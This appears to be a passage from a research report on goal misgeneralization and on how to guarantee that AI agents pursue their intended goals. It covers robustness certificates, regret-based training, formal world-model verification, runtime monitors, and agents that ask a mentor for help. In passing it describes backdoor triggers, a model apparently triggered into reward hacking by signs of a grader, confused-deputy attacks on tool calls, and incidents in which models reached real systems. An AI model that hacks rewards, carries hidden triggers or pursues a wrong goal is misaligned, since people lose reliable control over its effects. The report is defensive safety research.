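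Other evidence suggests that robust training can increase reliance on misleading cues. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains why with a linear model. In a simplified version, a model predicts a number y from two features. The relevant feature always equals y, and the misleading one equals y only in training. The prediction is the sum of the two features, weighted by w₁ and w₂ respectively, so any weights that sum to 1 predict perfectly in training. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of ε can move the prediction.

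| Limit on the attack | Relevant feature only (1, 0) | Both features equally (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| L2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| L∞ | ε | ε |

Under an L1 or L2 limit, the model is more robust if it also uses the misleading feature, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between the two features. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full ε, so using both gives no advantage. Even then, using the misleading feature helps if it has a larger scale. If it equals 3y in training, a weight of 1/3 on that feature alone predicts y perfectly, and the attacker can move the prediction by only ε/3.

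Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 robust image classifiers. One test used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with water birds on water and land birds on land in 95% of the training pictures. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network on the training pictures, then measured how much accuracy fell when bird and background did not match. Accuracy fell more than it did in ordinary networks for all ten classifiers trained against L2 attacks and for six of the ten trained against L∞ attacks.

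Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify exceptions. In their analysis, L∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a misleading cue if the cue is only moderately correlated with the label, or if the relevant feature is easier to separate. They found no consistent gain from L2 perturbations. Their experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data with two features, so it is unclear how often real tasks meet these conditions. In the corridor the correlation is perfect, because the coin is always in cell 10.

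Human-like perception would not show that an agent has the intended goal, because an agent can detect the coin perfectly and still not pursue it. In the corridor, the observation gives the coin's exact cell, but the always-right policy does not use it. Studies of image classifiers measure whether a network recognizes the same categories as people, which is at most one part of having the intended goal.

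### Ruling out small triggers

A certificate can rule out a policy that misbehaves when its observation changes slightly. Suppose a third agent seeks the coin as intended, except that it turns left whenever entry 2 of the coin's list is 0.1 or more. Someone may have planted this trigger, or training may have produced it by accident. Ordinary tests would probably miss it. An invariance certificate with a radius of 0.5 at the training observation rules it out, because a change of only 0.1 activates the trigger.

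How much a certificate helps depends on what else the developers know. Suppose the coin-seeker, the always-right policy and the agent with the trigger are equally likely at first. If half of all coin-seekers pass, the always-right policy always passes and the agent with the trigger never does, then their probabilities after a successful certificate are 33%, 67% and 0%, respectively. The certificate rules out the agent with the trigger, but the probability that the agent reliably seeks the coin is the same as before. If 80% of coin-seekers pass, that probability rises to 44%.

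Suppose the developers had already moved the coin to cell 3 and seen the agent follow it. That test excludes the always-right policy and leaves the other two at 50% each. The same certificate then raises the chance of a reliable coin-seeker to 100%. Certificates and tests in distinguishing situations complement each other, since each excludes a policy that the other might miss.

This gain applies only to triggers that fit within the radius around a certified input. The signs of a grader that trigger Hacker-Opus change a prompt by much more than a few characters, and certificates for language models do not cover such changes.

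### When robustness makes a wrong goal worse

Robustness also helps an agent pursue a wrong goal. Suppose that in deployment the coin is in cell 3 and cell 10 contains a glass vase, which the agent breaks if it gets there. A policy that always moves right, with an unlimited certified radius, breaks the vase every time, however noisy its sensors are. A less robust agent with the same goal might sometimes fail to reach cell 10 and leave the vase intact.

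A certificate that prevents capability failures can make goal misgeneralization more harmful. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, competence had the same effect when an agent followed a misleading partner.

Whether more robustness is worth having therefore depends on how likely the intended goal is. Let p be the probability that the agent has the intended goal, B the benefit when it succeeds at that goal, and H the harm when it succeeds at the wrong one. If robust training raises its success rate from 50% to 100% whichever goal it has, the expected outcome changes by

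0.5 × (pB − (1 − p)H)

If B and H are equal, this is positive whenever p is above 50%. If the harm is ten times the benefit, p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. A certificate under perturbed observations does not raise p in the corridor and often lowers it, so the developers need other evidence about the goal to tell whether the added robustness is an improvement.

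## Guarantees that could bear on goals

In the ten-cell corridor, only one certificate was evidence that the agent seeks the coin. It covered real changes in the coin's position and was based on whether the agent still reached the coin. To get a similar certificate for a larger environment, developers need to replace the distance with a description of the situations that could arise and a standard for how well the agent should do in each.

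### Training against the largest regret

A policy's *regret* in a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets, both measured under the intended goal. In the corridor, the always-right policy has a regret of 0 when the coin is in cell 10 and 1 when it is in cell 3. If one training level in a thousand has the coin in cell 3 and the rest have it in cell 10, the policy's average regret is 0.001, but its worst-case regret is 1.

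While ordinary reinforcement learning reduces an agent's average regret, *minimax expected regret* training reduces its worst-case regret. It adds an adversary that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each objective. Let V(π; Λ) be the average return of policy π under the intended goal when levels are drawn from the distribution Λ, and let V_max(Λ) be the highest average return any policy can get. Both theorems allow for a small shortfall ε because training is rarely perfect.

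The first theorem concerns ordinary training when returns lie between 0 and 1. As before, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment, and pursuing the proxy goal in one of them can cost more than C. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is best for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

V(π; training) ≥ V_max(training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < V_max(deployment) − βC

The theorem shows that the training objective permits such a policy. It does not show that training will produce one.

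The second theorem concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve. For every deployment distribution over the specified levels,

V(π; deployment) ≥ V_max(deployment) − ε

The proof takes three steps.

1. A policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.
2. The trained policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε.
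3. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.

Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every shift among these levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The theorem assumes a perfect adversary, but if the adversary falls short of the highest regret by δ, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + δ.

The second theorem does not depend on how far an input moves, and the developers do not need to know the proxy goal or which levels would reveal it. The standard has to be regret rather than the lowest return. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, every policy gets 0 there, so the lowest return is 0 both for a mouse that seeks cheese and for one that seeks the corner. Regret in that maze is 0 for both, so the adversary can look for other mazes where the two behave differently.

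### What the regret theorem assumes

The specified levels must include the situations that arise in deployment, and the developers must be able to train on those levels. The reward must also be correct in the rare levels where the goals lead to different behaviour. Otherwise the adversary can concentrate training on levels that reward the wrong behaviour.

A third assumption is that the model's input identifies which level it is in. This fails for the shop that changed its returns policy if one level has the 30-day limit, another has the 14-day limit, and the model receives only the question about the kettle. The lowest worst-case regret is then 0.5, which the model gets by answering at random. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which here allows a shortfall of ε + 0.5 even if every deployment customer falls under the 14-day rule. Including the current returns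 policy in the prompt restores the original guarantee. The method can therefore cover changed meaning if the system receives the new rule and the developers included rules of that kind in training.

Adaptive opponents raise the same difficulty. The theorem covers every distribution over the specified levels, including one an opponent picks after studying the policy. We can treat each possible opponent strategy as a level, including strategies that react during play. But an agent usually cannot see its opponent's strategy, so the weaker bound applies. In a game like Go, the set of strategies is also too large to search thoroughly.

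The definition gives every level the same set of actions, so it does not directly allow for new tools. Developers could include the list of enabled tools in the level, as with the fixed list of permissions, but a tool that nobody had thought of would be outside the specified set.

### Regret-based training in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner of the maze, and in the second it is usually on a dish. In the third, the agent uses keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

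To avoid the wrong goal, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the goals in the corner and chest worlds, and 1% in the dish world. The researchers compared it with two regret-based methods. One keeps a list of high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes small random edits to those levels. In the corner world, every version of these methods worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, and some worked at lower shares. The editing method with exact regret values did well in all three worlds at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000.

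Exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers could calculate because the mazes were small. The practical alternative is to subtract the agent's recent average return in a level from its highest return there. This estimate failed in the chest world. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it now opens one each time, its estimated regret is 0, although it is missing two chests. The adversary then drops the level as mastered. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

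The edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, such as moving the cheese, the method sometimes prevented the wrong goal even though none of the original training levels were distinguishing. This is encouraging, but someone had to choose to let edits move the cheese. The researchers also tested the trained agents on samples of levels and did not prove a bound on their worst-case regret, so the results are evidence for the training method but do not certify any of the agents.

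### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees about what a system's actions bring about. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. For a set 𝓜 of possible world models, a typical guarantee is

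P_M(the system violates the specification) ≤ δ, for every M in 𝓜

The warehouse robot that brakes 1.2 metres before the shelf is a small example. The world model gives the stopping distance for any tyre grip from 0.4 to 0.7. The specification is that the robot must not hit the shelf. The verifier is the calculation showing that the longest stopping distance, 1.15 metres, is less than 1.2 metres.

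Each part can be more or less rigorous, as these examples from Dalrymple and colleagues' scales show.

| Part | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | a causal model that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | ordinary language, which an AI system interprets | formal rules covering a broad notion of safety |
| Verifier | a standard set of tests | a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

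The approach does not depend on how developers built the AI system or whether anyone can interpret it, so it does not depend on the system's goal either. Suppose a verifier approves only plans that leave the glass vase in cell 10 intact. An agent that always tries to move right then cannot break the vase. The proof limits the harm a wrong goal can do, but it does not make the intended goal more likely, because an agent that never moves also leaves the vase intact.

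The specification can itself be a proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes against it. Specifications are much easier to write for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from colliding with anything.

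### The dispute over world models

Critics have focused on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather see researchers work directly on identifying threats. Another critic points to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had verified that its software would run as designed but had no proof that the spacecraft would land.

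*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees supports a proof that the temperature will not reach 60, even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The model needs to include everything that might happen, but it may also include things that won't.

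This answers the objection that the world is too complicated to predict exactly, but developers still have to work out how wide the limits must be. They need a reason to believe the temperature will stay below 50, just as users of a certificate need a reason to believe perturbations will stay within its radius. Wider limits are safer but can make the system useless. In Everett and colleagues' experiment, the vehicle allowed for such large sensor errors that it never reached its goal.

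According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Long tasks therefore need either a very reliable model or frequent checks.

The reply to critics suggests such checks. Software can compare what happens with what the model allows, and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when the two disagree. The verifier then needs to prove only that the cautious controller could still recover over the next few steps. NIST (2026) also favours continuous monitoring and updating for the security of AI systems, citing a proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI. But a monitor helps only if it detects the problem before the harm occurs. A driverless car that does not recognise cones as marking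 a closed lane may detect no conflict with its model until it is among the construction workers, and switching controllers alone cannot recover a payment.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. That is plausible, but the system's knowledge might be spread through a network in a form that nobody could audit or use in a proof.

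### Where this work stood in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among the research directions it surveys, and notes that sound models of how AI systems affect the world are still hard to construct. Verification has advanced faster for software, whose behaviour engineers can already describe formally. For example, Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic used an AI agent to fix bugs in an arithmetic library and prove that a faster version gave the same results as the original.

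*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in the same direction. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems under software control and now concentrates on cybersecurity. In the programme's updated thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Ammann, gives two reasons for the change: AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, and timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verifying "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general verification tools.

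These decisions mean that a major funder now expects results from code sooner than from robots or power grids. Proofs about physical systems may still be possible, and the tools are meant to support them eventually. Ammann also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

A system can satisfy every security property proved for it and still be open to attack. *Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proves six security properties for a system that controls what an AI may do and learn during its development. An exhaustive search of a limited set of cases found that the reference program satisfied all six, but also that tool calls were open to a *confused deputy* attack, in which someone without permission to do something gets a program with that permission to do it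 for them. Drechsler and Plump closed the gap by adding a requirement about where a request comes from.

If the assistant gets a new tool, developers would therefore have to add the tool's effects to the world model, check whether the specification still covers every relevant harm, and prove the guarantee again. A change of meaning requires a new specification. When the shop shortens its returns period, a proof that the assistant follows the 30-day rule remains valid but is no longer useful. If the specification instead refers to whatever policy is in force, one proof can cover both periods.

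This approach handles adaptive agents better than a distance ball does. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, so that the guarantee covers any adaptation within the set. They note that drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. A proof that allows for aggressive driving would still hold, whereas a safety record from millions of earlier miles might no longer be a reliable guide. However, a car that must be safe whatever other drivers do may never pull out of a side road.

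### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Minimax-regret training and proofs about a world model both require developers to describe the possible situations in advance. Alternatively, the agent could recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and ask a supervisor what to do. This requires no such description, but it assumes that the agent can notice the relevant difference in time and that the supervisor knows the right answer.

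*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested this in CoinRun with an agent trained only with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. A second agent, trained with the coin in varied positions, acted as supervisor and chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help.

In the simplest version, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty and set the thresholds based on training. For example, a threshold that would have made the agent ask in 20% of training steps also made it ask in close to 20% of steps in the new levels. By these measures, the agent was about as uncertain after the coin had moved as before.

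Asking for help still improved the results, even when requests were rare. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin. Asking at random times worked better than using any of the five measures, probably because the agent received help earlier in the level.

Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what training observations look like and flags unusual ones. A detector applied to the screen did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. One applied to the agent's internal representation did better, but only about as well as asking at random, and its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

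The researchers trained two other programs directly on the levels with moved coins to see how much better a program could do. At every step, each program chose either the agent's action or the supervisor's. The table shows how often each chose the supervisor's.

| What the program could see | Coin visible | No coin visible |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

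Both programs did much better than every other method, and better than the supervisor acting alone. The first had learned to ask for help when it saw the coin. The second asked near ledges, where the coin often lay, apparently because the agent's representation contained no information about the coin. If so, the agent could not have detected that the coin's new position was unusual. Both programs had trained on the shifted levels, so neither would be available before deployment.

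Suppose that without help the agent loses an average of L in deployment, all of it from pursuing the wrong goal. If it asks for help in time in a fraction c of the situations that cause this loss, and the supervisor is always right, the loss falls to roughly (1 − c)L. A guarantee would therefore need a lower limit on c. Random requests or a good detector may raise c, but Trinh and colleagues' experiment provides no such limit for untested kinds of shift.

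Some shifts would not lead an agent to ask for help. The customer's question about the kettle looks the same before and after the shop changes its policy, so the agent would see nothing unfamiliar in it. A new tool may be easy to notice when its description appears in the prompt, but in the Anthropic incidents the connection to the internet left the prompt unchanged. The real systems that the models then reached did offer clues, and the models could have prevented harm if they had acted on those clues by asking for help. Adaptive opponents can also deliberately lead an agent into situations where it is confident. KataGo was usually confident until just before it lost its ring of stones, so a rule of asking when uncertain would have triggered too late.

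### Predicting goals from training history

If developers could predict which goal a training procedure will produce, they could change the procedure or test situations where the predicted goal would do harm. The model that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents is a first attempt at such prediction. It has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters.

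The model replaces distance with a similarity learned from the agents' choices. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on object B, the predicted value of another object A is

value of A = target × similarity(A, B) / similarity(B, B)

Suppose a shared colour adds 1 to the similarity, a shared shape adds 4, and the target is 2. After training on a red cross, whose similarity to itself is 5, a blue cross has a value of 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 and a red ring has a value of 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. The model predicts that when the agent reaches one of these two objects, it will reach the blue cross about 77% of the time. Designers who wanted the agent to seek red things would then know before deployment to test it on a choice between the two.

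When fitted only to agents trained without distracting objects, the model also worked for agents trained with them. But all the agents used the same type of network and the same training algorithm, in one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Adding up the values of separate features suits coloured shapes but might not suit a language model's behaviour, because the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it.

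This approach gives a probability rather than a guarantee, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the feature list. The maze model has one internal value for each of ten colours and shapes, so it has no fitted value for an eleventh. To predict how an agent would use a new tool, researchers would need features that describe tools and data on how similar agents had used other tools. If a rule changed, the model could predict that an agent would keep following the old one, but people would have to supply the new right answer. Adaptive agents would be the hardest case, because an opponent can search for the choices that a generally accurate model gets wrong.
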